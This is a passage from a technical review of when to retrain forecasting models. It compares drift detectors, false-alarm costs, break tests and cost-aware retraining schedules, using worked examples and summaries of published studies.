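On a stable stream the game is fair, so a forecaster who retrains when the capital reaches 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever retraining by mistake, whatever the distribution of the errors.

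After a jump of one standard deviation, new errors rank at 0.76 on average. If the jump comes at the very start and there is a long record to rank the errors against, the capital reaches 100 after about 28 observations. A late jump takes far longer to detect, because the bets lose money while the errors are stable. In simulations by Vovk and colleagues, the median capital after a million stable observations was 10^−1720, a loss of about 98% per thousand observations. After 10,000 stable observations, it would take more than 200 observations after the jump to recover the loss.

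One test of the method trained models to predict the quality of white wines, then switched them to red ones. With signed errors, the median delay before an alarm ranged from 55 to 156 wines across four types of model. Using absolute errors lengthened the delay for every model, and for the slowest it rose from 156 to 720. A score that ignored quality and measured only how unusual a wine's chemistry was raised an alarm after 29 wines, but it also reacts to unfamiliar inputs that the model handles well.

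To deal with late changes, Vovk and colleagues apply the logic of CUSUM to the betting, measuring how much the capital has grown since its lowest point. The related Shiryaev-Roberts statistic adds up the growth since every past date, and its average run length, the average time to a false alarm, is at least the chosen threshold. With a threshold of a million, the average in simulations was 1.125 million observations and the median 0.78 million. Forecasters who need to plan ahead may find the time to a false alarm too variable, so Vovk and colleagues also propose a fixed retraining date, with an early refit only on strong evidence and at most a 3% chance of a needless one.

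Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that even these versions can be slow. In their examples, the plain martingale's delay grows in proportion to the time before the change, and the delay of the CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts versions grows with the square root of the run length. This happens because bets placed before the change still affect the result. They fix this by starting a new bettor at every observation, each with its own capital of 1, and combining the winnings. With equal weights, the method guarantees an average run length. With weights that sum to at most 1, it limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

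The delay then approaches ln(ARL)/D as the run length grows, where ARL is the average run length and D measures how much the new distribution differs from the old. For a jump of δ standard deviations in normal errors, D is δ²/2, so a run length of 10,000 and a jump of one standard deviation give a delay of about 18 observations. By Siegmund's formula, a one-sided CUSUM with the same run length needs 15, but only if the forecaster knows the distribution. In one simulation with jumps of 1.2 standard deviations, the new method detected the latest changes about 350 times faster than the plain martingale. Its run-length version also limits early false alarms. At a run length of 10,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first 100 observations is at most 1%, which an average run length alone does not guarantee.

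The theory requires independent observations before and after a single change. A slowly drifting level, a weekly cycle or correlated errors all violate exchangeability, so the capital can grow even when there is no break. Vovk and colleagues suggest feeding in new observations in shuffled batches, which hides the dependence within a batch but not a drift from one batch to the next.

### Alarms for harmful changes only

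A test of exchangeability can fire at a change that does the forecasts no harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore monitor the loss directly. They compute an upper confidence bound on the model's normal loss from held-out data, and a lower bound on its average live loss so far. The trigger fires when

lower bound on live loss > upper bound on normal loss + tolerance

The tolerance is the rise in loss that the forecaster is willing to accept. The lower bound is a confidence sequence, wide enough to hold at all times at once. If the true average loss never exceeds the normal loss plus the tolerance, the probability that the alarm ever fires is at most α, the sum of the error probabilities of the two bounds. This guarantee holds however the live data drift, provided the observations are independent and the loss has a known upper limit. A forecaster who monitors squared errors must therefore cap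 them, as with ADWIN, or instead monitor the share of true values that fall outside the published range.

In one test, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and then corrupted the images. Moving the digits sideways consistently raised the alarm, but other corruptions just as visible to people often did not, because the network still classified the digits correctly.

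The average live loss covers the whole period since monitoring began, so it suffers from the same dilution as DDM. Suppose the share of values outside the range rises from 10% to 30% after 1,000 stable forecasts, and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. Even with no uncertainty, the average passes 15% only after 333 more forecasts. If the upper bound on the normal loss is another 2.5 points too high, as in one of their simulations with 1,000 held-out observations, the average must pass 17.5%, which takes 600 forecasts. Starting a new test at every observation removes the dilution but weakens the guarantee to an average run length of 1/α. At α = 0.05 that is 20 observations, so a forecaster who wants 1,000 must use α = 0.001. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) offers another way to detect a rise in loss, with a shorter delay for larger rises.

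There can also be too few true values for tight bounds. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, fill the gaps with another model's predictions and use the few true values to correct the resulting bias. The loss estimate stays unbiased however poor those predictions are, and the limit on false alarms is the same. Every monitoring step still needs some true values, so the method still has to wait for them at long horizons.

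Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, combine the betting idea with a limit on the loss. If a is the highest acceptable average loss and ℓ_t is the loss at time t, between 0 and 1, the capital changes by

W_t = W_{t−1} · (1 + λ(ℓ_t − a))

The forecaster chooses the stake λ using only past data and raises an alarm when the capital reaches 1/α. Suppose the published range should contain 90% of true values, so a = 0.1, and take λ = 2 and α = 0.05. Each value outside the range multiplies the capital by 2.8, and each value inside multiplies it by 0.8. If the true rate of values outside the range is 10%, the average factor is exactly 1, so the capital does not grow on average. If the rate is 30% from the start, the capital reaches the threshold of 20 after about 20 forecasts. If the rate rises to 30% only after 100 stable forecasts,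 a typical capital has shrunk to about 0.00006 by then, and detection takes about 84 more forecasts. Letting the stake fall towards zero while losses are normal reduces this delay.

This method does not need independent losses. It assumes instead that, when nothing is wrong, the expected loss at every step, given everything seen so far, is at most a. Clustered errors violate that condition even if the long-run error rate is right. If a value outside the range makes another more likely the next day, the next day's expected loss is above 10%, and the trigger may fire even though the model's ranges contain 90% of values in the long run.

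## What happens when noise triggers retraining

Any threshold low enough to catch real changes will sometimes fire on a stable series. The harm from these false alarms depends on how the forecaster responds.

### Chasing noise

If the level is constant and the forecaster adjusts the forecast by the full amount of each error, the next forecast always equals the last observed value. Its expected squared error is 2σ², twice the σ² of a forecast at the true level.

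The statistician W. Edwards Deming demonstrated the same thing with an experiment in which, as the Deming Institute describes it, someone drops marbles through a funnel onto paper, aiming for a target. Quality America's *tampering effects and diagnosis* quotes Deming's four rules for aiming. The first rule keeps the funnel fixed. The second moves it after each drop to cancel the last miss, which doubles the variance because each landing point then contains the scatter of two drops. Deming called such adjustments tampering. The last rule places the funnel wherever the previous marble landed, and the marbles wander further and further from the target. Forecasters avoid that outcome because a forecast usually does not move the series it predicts.

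Deming's result depends on a stable process. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objected that stability is rare in continuous-process industries, where active control has worked well for decades. In the running example, either side can be right, depending on how much the level drifts. If the level takes random steps of variance q, the last value forecasts better than the mean of any longer window once q exceeds 2σ². At q = 0.0003, with σ² = 1, the last value's excess squared error is about 1.0, compared with 0.02 for a window of 100.

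### How one false alarm leads to another

Most triggers fire only occasionally, but the forecaster often responds by discarding old data, which are still useful if nothing has changed. Cutting the window from 200 observations to 20 raises the excess error of the mean from 0.005 to 0.050, a small increase compared with the noise variance of 1. For a regression with ten parameters, the same cut roughly doubles the expected live error, from 1.05 to 2.11.

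The larger errors can then set off the trigger again. Suppose the forecaster sets the limit at three standard deviations, estimated from the training error. With ten parameters, 200 observations and roughly normal errors, a false alarm comes about once in 230 observations. Cutting the window to 20 observations lowers the training error to 0.50 and raises the live error to 2.11, so a false alarm comes about once in seven observations. A forecaster who cuts the window at every alarm may never collect enough data to bring the false alarm rate back down.

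The values that set off the alarm are also a biased sample. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a run of ten errors can push a CUSUM over its limit only if the errors average at least one standard deviation. Refitting the mean to those ten values therefore makes the level wrong by at least one standard deviation, whereas ten ordinary values would typically give an error of about 0.3 standard deviations. CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation in about ten observations, so a second alarm soon follows, this time for a real error introduced by the first retraining.

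A single outlier also distorts a short window more than a long one. A value five standard deviations too high moves the mean of 200 observations by 0.025 standard deviations and the mean of 20 by 0.25. If the outlier caused the cut, the shorter window will contain it. *Robust Outlier Detection and Low-Latency Concept Drift Adaptation for Data Stream Regression* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways outliers mislead a forecaster. They can distort the fitted parameters enough to hide a real drift, or a series of them can look like a sudden drift and cause an unnecessary reset. In the paper's simulated streams, the precision of standard detectors fell as the share of outliers rose.

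*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) warns that frequent false alarms also lead engineers to ignore alerts or switch them off. It tested five input-drift detectors in simulated 30-day monitoring cycles. Tightening the thresholds to account for the number of tests cut false alarms substantially, but often made the detectors less sensitive to real drift.

### The price of a mistake

Suppose an alarm suggests that the level jumped by δ 20 observations ago. The forecaster can keep a sliding window of 200 observations, or cut it to the last 20 and let it grow back. We compare these options over the next 180 forecasts, after which both windows contain almost the same data.

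The cut window has no bias, and its excess error is σ²/20 at first, σ²/21 next, and so on down to σ²/199. These add up to about 2.3σ². The full window has an excess of σ²/200 from noise at every forecast, or 0.9σ² in total. It also starts with 180 old values and loses one per step, so its squared bias is (180/200)²δ² at first, then (179/200)²δ², and so on, which adds up to about 49δ². With σ² = 1, the totals are:

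| Size of jump δ | Keep 200 observations | Cut to the last 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 0.17 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.3 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 49.9 | 2.3 |

Ignoring jumps smaller than about 0.17 noise standard deviations gives better forecasts. Cutting the window unnecessarily increases the loss by 1.4, while missing a jump of one standard deviation increases it by 47.6, so cutting reduces the loss on average even if only 3% of alarms come from jumps of that size.

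That comparison understates the harm of false alarms because it treats the last 20 values as an ordinary sample. If ten of them are a run that averaged one standard deviation too high and set off the alarm, cutting the window adds about 6.5σ² of squared forecast error, while keeping it adds about 1.3σ². Cutting then reduces error on average only if at least about 10% of alarms are real. The required share is higher for larger models. With ten parameters and an ordinary sample, a needless cut adds about 21σ², and over 40% of alarms have to come from jumps of one standard deviation before cutting reduces error on average. These figures exclude the money cost of refitting.

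### Breaks that are too small to matter

The forecaster has to judge the size of a jump from noisy data. Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, designed a test for this decision. Their null hypothesis is that a break occurred but was just large enough to make forecasts from the whole window and from post-break data equally accurate, whereas the null hypothesis of a standard break test is that nothing has changed.

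For the mean forecaster, the test statistic is

W = (n₀n₁/n) · d²/σ²

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of observations before and after the break, n is their sum, and d is the difference between the two means. With 180 old values and 20 new ones, W = 18d²/σ². Replacing d by the true jump δ gives the standardised break size, which Boot and Pick call ζ (zeta). The two forecasts are equally accurate when ζ = 1, here at δ = 0.24. The break-even point over 180 forecasts was lower, at 0.17, because the cut window keeps growing while old values linger in the full one.

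If nothing has changed, W is the square of a standard normal variable and has a 5% chance of exceeding 3.84. At the break-even size, W is the square of a normal variable with mean 1, and the 5% critical value rises to 7.00. In the example, the two means must then differ by 0.62 instead of 0.46 before the forecaster cuts the window. At that threshold the test detects a jump of one standard deviation about 94% of the time, but a jump of 0.3 only about 9% of the time, although cutting the window would help there too. A forecaster who is more worried about missed jumps than false alarms could use a significance level above 5%.

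These critical values assume a known break date. When the forecaster searches the window for the most likely date, Donald Andrews's standard test has a critical value of 8.85, while Boot and Pick's values range from 11.37 for a break late in the window to 23.71 for one near the start. The estimated date of an early break tends to be too late, so discarding the data before it also removes useful post-break observations. Like other break tests, Boot and Pick's has trouble detecting recent breaks, and their main tables do not cover breaks in the last 30 observations of a 200-observation window.

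In a regression, the test weights the change in each coefficient by the current value of its input. A large change in a coefficient has little effect on the next forecast if its input is currently close to zero.

Boot and Pick applied Andrews' test and their own to 130 monthly US macroeconomic and financial series, using 120-month windows and forecasting from 1970 to 2015. With a model based on the last month's value, Andrews' test found a break in 21.9% of windows and theirs in 10.2%. With six months of past values, the shares were 11.4% and 3.7%. In the samples after the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, however, the two tests found about the same number of breaks.

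Choosing the window with their test also gave better forecasts. Over the windows where at least one test found a break, squared error was 5.2% lower than with Andrews' test for the smaller model and 7.1% lower for the larger one. These gains are relative to acting on Andrews' test, the standard one, so they do not show that acting on breaks forecasts better than ignoring them all.

### False alarms and retraining time

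Tosi and Theobald (2023), in *OPTWIN*, measured how false alarms affect retraining time. Their detector, also called OPTWIN, keeps a sliding window of a model's errors and splits it into an older and a newer part. ADWIN tests many splits, whereas OPTWIN calculates a single one from the window's length, the confidence level and the smallest shift the user wants to catch. It then compares the means of the two parts with a t-test and their variances with an F-test. It raises an alarm if either test is significant and the average error has not fallen. Noisier data can set off the variance test even when no new model would forecast better.

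Tosi and Theobald ran OPTWIN and five older detectors on simulated streams with known drift dates, repeating each experiment 30 times. The table gives averages per run. OPTWIN has ranges because it was run with three settings for the smallest shift it should detect.

| Detector | False alarms | Delay, in observations |
|---|---|---|
| OPTWIN | 0.17 to 0.32 | 121 to 414 |
| DDM | 0.73 | 569 |
| ADWIN | 4.39 | 132 |
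| EDDM | 8.22 | 1,128 |
| STEPD | 34.93 | 197 |
| ECDD | 67.22 | 132 |

Three of the older detectors accept only a record of whether each prediction was right or wrong, so they ran on fewer of the streams and the averages are not strictly comparable. On one stream, ADWIN's false alarms came immediately after correct ones, because its window still held data from before the drift.

In a second experiment, Tosi and Theobald measured retraining time. They trained a neural network to classify images, then swapped the labels of two classes at four points in a long stream. Each alarm started extra training equal to three passes through the training images. ADWIN raised 15 alarms, 11 of them false, and the network trained on 61,562 batches of images. OPTWIN raised five, one of them false, and the network trained on 23,430. Total running time was 945 seconds with ADWIN and 781 with OPTWIN, a reduction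 of 17%. Tosi and Theobald report 21% because they divide the saving by OPTWIN's time.

Fewer false alarms did not produce better predictions. In a third experiment, a simple classifier started learning again from scratch at every alarm. On simulated streams, its average accuracy was 79.7% with ADWIN and 79.3 to 79.7% with OPTWIN. On two real data sets, about electricity prices and forest cover, ECDD gave the highest accuracy, 88.5%, compared with 81.6 to 84.6% for OPTWIN. ECDD had raised the most false alarms on the simulated streams, and on the electricity data it raised 426 alarms, more than twice as many as any other detector. Nobody knows when the real data drifted, so many of those alarms may have been correct. The classifier also needs few observations to recover from a reset, so a needless reset does little harm to its accuracy, as with the mean forecaster. Fewer false alarms also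 save training time, which matters more for models that are slow to train.

### Waiting before acting

The simplest safeguard is to check an alarm on new observations before acting on it. *Hierarchical Change-Detection Tests* (Alippi, Boracchi and Roveri, 2017) pairs a fast detector with a slower, more thorough test that runs only after the detector fires. *Black-Mamba* (2026) applies a related idea to neural forecasters, updating them only once enough evidence has accumulated. Its proof that this limits false triggers assumes that past data cannot predict the noise, so correlated errors would weaken the guarantee.

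After an alarm, a forecaster can keep the old model for ten more observations and retrain only if the new errors average at least half a standard deviation in the direction of the alarm. Noise passes this check about 6% of the time, and a jump of one standard deviation passes about 94% of the time. After a real jump of that size, the ten extra forecasts from the old model add about 10σ² to the total squared error, compared with about 0.7σ² for a mean refitted at once to ten post-jump values. By the earlier calculation, each false alarm avoided reduces the total by about 5σ², so waiting lowers the overall error if false alarms outnumber such jumps by about two to one.

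Wang and colleagues wait for only one more observation. If an error exceeds about two standard deviations and the next one does not, they treat the first as an outlier and keep it out of the drift detector. This removes isolated outliers with almost no delay, but it also removes some evidence of small drifts. After the mean error jumps by one standard deviation, 84% of errors beyond the limit are followed by one within it and so never reach the detector. The average shift in the remaining errors is about 0.77 standard deviations instead of 1.

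A minimum gap between retrainings stops one alarm from leading to a string of retrainings. OPTWIN, for example, collects 30 errors after each reset before it tests again. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) counts further alarms within a set period after a detected drift as repeated alarms, not false ones, because the drift is real. Retraining after each of these alarms may still be wasteful.

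During the minimum gap between retrains, the forecaster cannot respond to a second change. If the model stays frozen for a gap of 30 observations, a jump of one standard deviation just after a reset adds 30σ² to the total squared error. The gap also delays correction of a bad refit, whereas a CUSUM with a head start is more sensitive just after retraining. For forecasts at horizon h, the gap should be at least h observations, since the new model has no errors to test before then.

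### Fitting with a robust loss

A robust loss limits the influence of an outlier in the training window. Huber's loss, one of several that Wang and colleagues tested, squares small errors but grows only linearly for large ones. At its usual setting, an outlier of five standard deviations among 20 values moves the estimated level by about 0.09 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary mean. With normal noise and no outliers, a Huber estimate needs about 5% more data than the mean for the same accuracy, and the median needs 57% more.

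Robust losses are also slower to follow a real jump, because the first values from the new level look like outliers. If the level rises by five standard deviations and four of the window's 20 values come from the new level, the mean moves by 1.0 standard deviation and the Huber estimate by only about 0.4. The forecaster can avoid this lag by cutting the window once a jump is confirmed.

### Blending the old and new forecasts

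The forecaster can average the full-window and post-break forecasts instead of choosing one. Boot and Pick show that, for a known break date, the best weight on the full-window forecast is 1/(1 + ζ), with the rest on the post-break forecast. Because ζ is unknown, they replace it with the test statistic W.

Suppose the last 20 values average 10.4 and the 180 before them average 10.0. Then W is 18 · 0.4² = 2.88, and the full-window mean of 10.04 gets a weight of 0.26, so the blended forecast is 10.31. The table gives the excess squared error of the next forecast for jumps of different sizes, assuming the break date is known.

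| Size of jump δ | Full window of 200 | Last 20 only | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.026 |
| 0.3 | 0.078 | 0.050 | 0.046 |
| 1 | 0.815 | 0.050 | 0.057 |

Blending cuts the extra error from a false alarm by about half and adds little error after a large jump. It still does worse than the full window if nothing has changed, because noise makes W too large on average. In Boot and Pick's simulations with an unknown break date, the blend beat the post-break forecast for nearly all break sizes and dates but lost to the full-window forecast when the break was small. They therefore recommend a test before blending as well. The forecaster also has to keep two models running.

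### Testing the new model on later data

The forecaster can compare the new model with the old one before replacing it, but the comparison is misleading if it uses the data that set off the alarm or trained the new model. In the earlier CUSUM example, ten values averaged one standard deviation too high by chance. On those values, the new mean's average squared error is 1.0 lower than the old mean's, which is the square of the gap between them. The true level is still where the old model put it, so on later values the new mean's expected squared error is 1.0 higher.

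Even without an alarm, comparing the new model's training error with the old model's live error favours the new model. In the ten-parameter example, a model fitted to the last 20 observations has an error of 0.50 on them, compared with 1.06 for a model fitted to the 180 before them. The new model's live error is 2.11, so a forecaster who trusted the comparison would replace the better model with one that has about twice the error. Searching the same data for the break date biases the comparison further, which is why Boot and Pick's critical values rise so much when the date is unknown.

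A fair comparison of the old and new models uses only values that arrived after the new model's last training value. At longer horizons, the test forecasts must also not overlap the training targets. *Continuous Evolution Pool* (2025) avoids overlap in its online tests by moving forward a whole horizon at a time, so it updates less often.

Testing on later data takes time. If the old model is off by δ, the test needs roughly 25σ²/δ² forecasts, or about 275 in the earlier example, where δ was 0.3. The old model's error adds δ² to the expected squared error of each forecast, so keeping it in use during the test adds about 25σ² in total, whatever the size of the jump. Retraining on a false alarm adds far less than that for the mean forecaster, but a comparable 21σ² for a ten-parameter model.

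*Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the harm from false alarms by running three models side by side on the batches of data that follow an alarm: the old model, one that adapts to the batch that set off the alarm, and one that adapts to the batch before it. Whichever model is ahead makes the next forecasts. The model that performs best is then kept, and the result also resets the alarm threshold. If the old model performs best, the alarm was probably false and the threshold rises. If the model that adapted earlier performs best, the threshold falls.

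On airline flight data, this procedure cut alarms from 36 to 3 and raised accuracy from 48.6% to 58.3%. Lu and colleagues also prove that the best changing threshold is at least as good as the best fixed one, which must be true because a fixed threshold is a special case of a changing one. The proof does not show that their procedure finds the best changing threshold.

The experiments are better evidence. The procedure improved accuracy in most of them but lowered it in some tests where the model learned only after an alarm. With one detector on the airline data, accuracy fell from 55.6% to 52.2%. Running three models also takes up to three times as much computation while the comparison lasts, and a forecaster whose trigger fires constantly would need the extra computation all the time.

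## Weighing the cost of retraining against the cost of an outdated model

The comparisons so far counted only forecast errors. Retraining also takes computing time and staff time to check the new model, which may fail in use. To weigh all this against forecast errors, the forecaster has to express both in the same unit. If one unit of squared error costs a retailer £100 and a retraining costs £6, then c, the cost of a retraining in units of squared error, is 0.06.

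### The best interval under steady drift

In the running example, the level takes a random step of variance q every period, and a frozen forecast does not include any steps after the fit. Its staleness is the amount by which its expected squared error exceeds that of a model refitted now, which is kq after k steps.

If the forecaster retrains every r steps, staleness rises from 0 to (r − 1)q and then starts again, so it averages q(r − 1)/2. The retraining itself costs c/r per step. The total cost per step is

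c/r + q(r − 1)/2

and it is smallest at

r = √(2c/q)

With c = 0.06 and q = 0.0003, the best interval is 20 steps.

| Steps between retrainings | Retraining cost per step | Average staleness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0600 | 0 | 0.0600 |
| 10 | 0.0060 | 0.0014 | 0.0074 |
| 20 | 0.0030 | 0.0029 | 0.0059 |
| 40 | 0.0015 | 0.0059 | 0.0074 |
| 200 | 0.0003 | 0.0299 | 0.0302 |

A forecaster who thinks q is four times its true value retrains every 10 steps, and one who thinks it is a quarter of its true value retrains every 40. Either mistake raises the total by about 26%. The interval is inversely proportional to the square root of q, so a fourfold error in q changes the interval only by a factor of two. A fourfold error in c has the same effect. A hundredfold error in q leads to an interval of 2 or 200 steps and raises the total to about five times the minimum.

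Such large errors are possible because changes in the series are a poor guide to q, as they are to choosing the window length. The forecaster can instead measure staleness directly by freezing models at many past dates and comparing them with fresh ones 100 steps later. In the example, the true difference is 0.03, and measuring it with 1,000 observations gives a standard error of roughly 0.025. This is imprecise but enough to rule out an estimate a hundred times too high. The forecaster should also measure each series separately, since the best interval in *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) was three to four weeks for one set of sales data and eight to ten for another.

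The formula assumes that a new model is ready immediately. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) simulated a delay for training and deployment, during which the old model stays in use. A delay of L steps adds Lq to the average staleness whatever the retraining interval, so the best interval stays the same unless it is shorter than the delay. With L = 20, the delay adds 0.006 per step, about as much as the total cost in the example. No retraining can start in the simulation while another is in progress, so a delay longer than the interval also blocks some retrainings. For example, a 520-step delay blocks every second retraining on a 500-step schedule.

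The formula also uses only the average speed of drift. Random jumps of one noise standard deviation, equally likely to go up or down and arriving about once in 3,300 steps, also give q = 0.0003. A forecaster who follows the 20-step schedule then retrains about 165 times between jumps, almost always without benefit. A trigger therefore helps most when jumps are rare and large.

### Judging when staleness has cost enough

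Retraining only when the staleness expected in the next step exceeds c means waiting too long. This rule counts the benefit of a new model for one step, although the forecaster will use the model for many. In the example, it retrains after 200 steps, ten times the best interval.

Under steady drift, the forecaster should retrain when the staleness added up since the last retraining reaches the retraining cost c. After 20 steps this sum is 0.057, almost exactly c. If staleness grows in some other pattern that repeats after every retraining, the forecaster should retrain when the current staleness reaches the average cost per step, which is the sum of c and the accumulated staleness divided by the number of steps since the last retraining. In the steady-drift example, both are about 0.006 at 20 steps.

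*Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (Katz, 2026) tested the one-step rule in simulations of a Bayesian regression. A frozen model made the forecasts while a shadow copy kept learning, and the gap between them measured staleness. The one-step policy retrained when the expected loss from waiting one more period exceeded the cost of retraining. Another policy retrained when the gap crossed a threshold tuned on simulated data. Averaged over 72 settings with drift, the one-step policy cost 16% more than a tuned CUSUM, while the tuned threshold cost 2.5% less. Katz notes that a full solution would take later periods into account, which could move the boundary for retraining. Going by the arithmetic above, the boundary would usually be lower.

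For sudden breaks, the forecaster can compare costs using the probability that a break has happened. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) recommends retraining when

probability of a shift > churn cost / bias cost

The churn cost is the loss from retraining needlessly, and the bias cost is the loss that builds up if an outdated model is not retrained. Katz gives the threshold for retraining, as a probability that the model is out of date, as churn cost / (churn cost + waiting cost). If the waiting cost is the bias cost minus the churn cost, this threshold simplifies to churn cost / bias cost.

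In the previous section's example, cutting the window needlessly added 1.4 to the total squared error, and keeping the old data after a jump of one standard deviation added a squared bias of 49. With a retraining cost of c in the same units, the threshold probability of a jump is (1.4 + c)/49, which rises from 3% when c is near zero to 13% at c = 5 and 44% at c = 20.

The forecaster still needs the probability of a shift, which depends on how often shifts happen. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* suggests assuming a higher probability around known events, such as a price change or a product launch, and requiring stronger evidence in quiet periods.

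### CARA and its staleness cost

*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) proposes the Cost-Aware Retraining Algorithm (CARA), based on the idea that drift matters only where the forecaster needs predictions. If an estate agent's customers ask only about mansions, a change in the price of studio flats does not justify retraining.

CARA therefore estimates the loss near each query, meaning each input that needs a prediction. For a query q, a model M and a batch D of recent data with known outcomes, the staleness cost is

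(1/|D|) · Σ sim(q, x) · ℓ(M, x, y)

The sum runs over the data points in D, ℓ is the model's loss on a point, and sim(q, x) is close to 1 when x resembles the query and close to 0 when it doesn't. CARA adds this up over all queries, then subtracts the same sum computed on the model's training batch.

The user sets the cost of retraining in the same unit as the staleness cost. For example, if retraining takes five seconds and the user would accept 150 wrong predictions to avoid it, the cost is 150. CARA has three versions. One retrains when the current staleness cost crosses a threshold, another when the accumulated cost does, and the third at a fixed interval. For each version, a search over past data finds the threshold or interval with the lowest total cost, which CARA then keeps fixed.

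On three real data sets, the total cost of CARA's threshold version was 6 to 26% higher than that of the best schedule chosen in hindsight. The total was 74 to 286% higher for ADWIN, which shrinks its window when older and newer errors differ, and 57 to 157% higher for DDM. These totals use CARA's estimate of staleness, which favours CARA because its search minimises the same estimate.

In Mahadevan and Mathioudakis's averages on the real data, CARA was no more accurate than the drift detectors, although they write that it was. On electricity prices, CARA's threshold version was right 68% of the time, compared with 72% for ADWIN and 73% for DDM. Its savings came from retraining less often, 2.4 times on average, compared with 20 for ADWIN and 11.6 for DDM.

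Apart from the similarity weights, CARA's cost is again the surprise loss. Regol and colleagues object that this assumes the task stays equally difficult. If only the noise variance rises, the surprise loss also rises, although the true staleness is zero. They also object that the similarity weights work only if the data barely drift, that CARA needs some of the new data before it can decide, and that its search is too slow to repeat as new results arrive.

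They also object, less convincingly, that CARA's total cost differs from the real one because CARA subtracts the loss of a model that is always up to date, and that the two match only if the cost of retraining depends on the schedule. But the subtracted loss is the same for every schedule, so it doesn't affect which schedule has the lowest total cost. The real difficulty is that CARA has to estimate that loss from old data.

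### Forecasting the loss of present and future models

Regol and colleagues define the total cost of a schedule as

α · (number of retrainings) + (sum of the average loss in each period)

α is the cost of retraining once divided by the cost of one period's predictions if all of them were wrong. At α = 0.9, for example, retraining recovers its cost if it lowers the error rate by 15 percentage points for six periods.

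A forecaster who knew all future losses could choose the best retraining schedule. Regol and colleagues predict the losses instead. They train a model in each of seven past periods and record its error rate in later periods, which gives 21 results. A linear regression on these results predicts the error rate of any model in any later period, including models not yet trained. The regression uses the training period, the test period, the time between them, and a measure of how far the average inputs have recently moved. New results go into the regression as they arrive.

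In each period, the method predicts the total cost of retraining now and of keeping the model, including the costs of later decisions. These totals are uncertain, so the method compares their 95% quantiles, the levels that each total should exceed only 5% of the time. Suppose keeping the model has a median cost of 0.05 and a 95% quantile of 0.12, while retraining will almost certainly cost 0.07. The method would retrain, although a comparison of medians would favour keeping the model.

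In practice the quantile matters less than in this example. The method gives every predicted error rate the same variance, so the two totals have nearly the same spread and the quantile should seldom change the decision. In a test on six data sets, using the 95% quantile instead of the median lowered the total by 0.3 to 4.2% on five and raised it by 0.7% on the sixth, electricity prices.

The electricity task is to predict whether the price in New South Wales will rise or fall. The table compares the method with ADWIN at its 5% setting, CARA's threshold version, and the best schedule with perfect foresight. Each entry is an average over repeated trials.

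| Schedule | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Total cost, α = 0.9 | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Total cost, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| CARA | 0.0 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 2.73 |
| Regol and colleagues | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Perfect foresight | 0.0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

ADWIN does not take the price of retraining as an input, so it retrains equally often whether retraining is cheap or expensive. When retraining is expensive, ADWIN's one retraining improves accuracy but costs more than it saves. The method of Regol and colleagues almost never retrains at that price, which is nearly the best policy. When retraining is cheap, their method's total cost is 9% lower than ADWIN's but 16% higher than that of a policy with perfect foresight, because the method retrains less than half as often as it should.

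Small differences in the table mean little. At the high price, neither CARA nor the perfect-foresight schedule ever retrained, so their totals should be equal, yet they differ by 0.10. The trials must have differed in some way. Regol and colleagues also ran CARA on the staleness cost without subtracting the loss on the training batch, so their version differs slightly from Mahadevan and Mathioudakis's.

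Over a range of retraining costs, the method had the lowest average total cost on six of seven data sets, and CARA narrowly beat it on the seventh, flight delays. On a set of game reviews, when the retraining cost was low, the method retrained about as often as it should but at the wrong times, and it did worse than methods that retrained more. On the same data, the total cost rose by more than 1% only when α was far from its correct value, which fits the flat minimum of the interval formula.

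Regol and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the number of worthwhile retrainings. If there are T periods, and models trained one period apart never differ in error rate by more than L, the best schedule has at most T − √(α/L) retrainings. With T = 8, L = 0.01 and α = 0.9, the limit is negative, so the forecaster should never retrain. The limit is loose. On one synthetic data set, the best schedule had no retrainings once α reached about 0.5, but the limit ruled them out only above 0.96.

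These experiments all use classification tasks with only eight decision points, and each decision on the electricity data covers a batch of 2,000 records. A streaming forecaster may face thousands of decisions and a loss with no upper limit. Regol and colleagues describe a version of the method for such losses, which replaces the bounded distribution of error rates with a log-normal one, but they don't test it in their experiments.

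### Retraining less often as data accumulate

Even when the pattern being forecast is stable, retraining can help because a model fitted to more data is usually better. In *How to Retrain Online Models Optimally with Few Updates* (2026), Sima, Wu and colleagues study how few retrainings are enough. They assume that labels are noise-free, meaning that some model in the class predicts every outcome correctly, and that each retraining may use all the data so far.

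Their simplest schedule retrains after 1, 2, 4, 8 observations and so on. They prove that its total loss is at most twice that of retraining at every step, if extra data never make the model worse on average. For example, the model fitted to 64 observations makes the next 64 forecasts. Constant retraining would have made the previous 32 forecasts with models fitted to fewer than 64 observations, which are no better on average. So the loss on the 64 forecasts is at most twice the loss of constant retraining on those 32. The same argument applies to every later block, and a similar check covers the first few forecasts.

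This proof doesn't use the noise-free assumption, so the schedule also works for the mean forecaster when the level is constant. Over the first 1,024 observations, retraining at every step gives a total excess error of about 7.5σ². Retraining only when the number of observations has doubled gives 10σ², but takes ten retrainings instead of more than a thousand.

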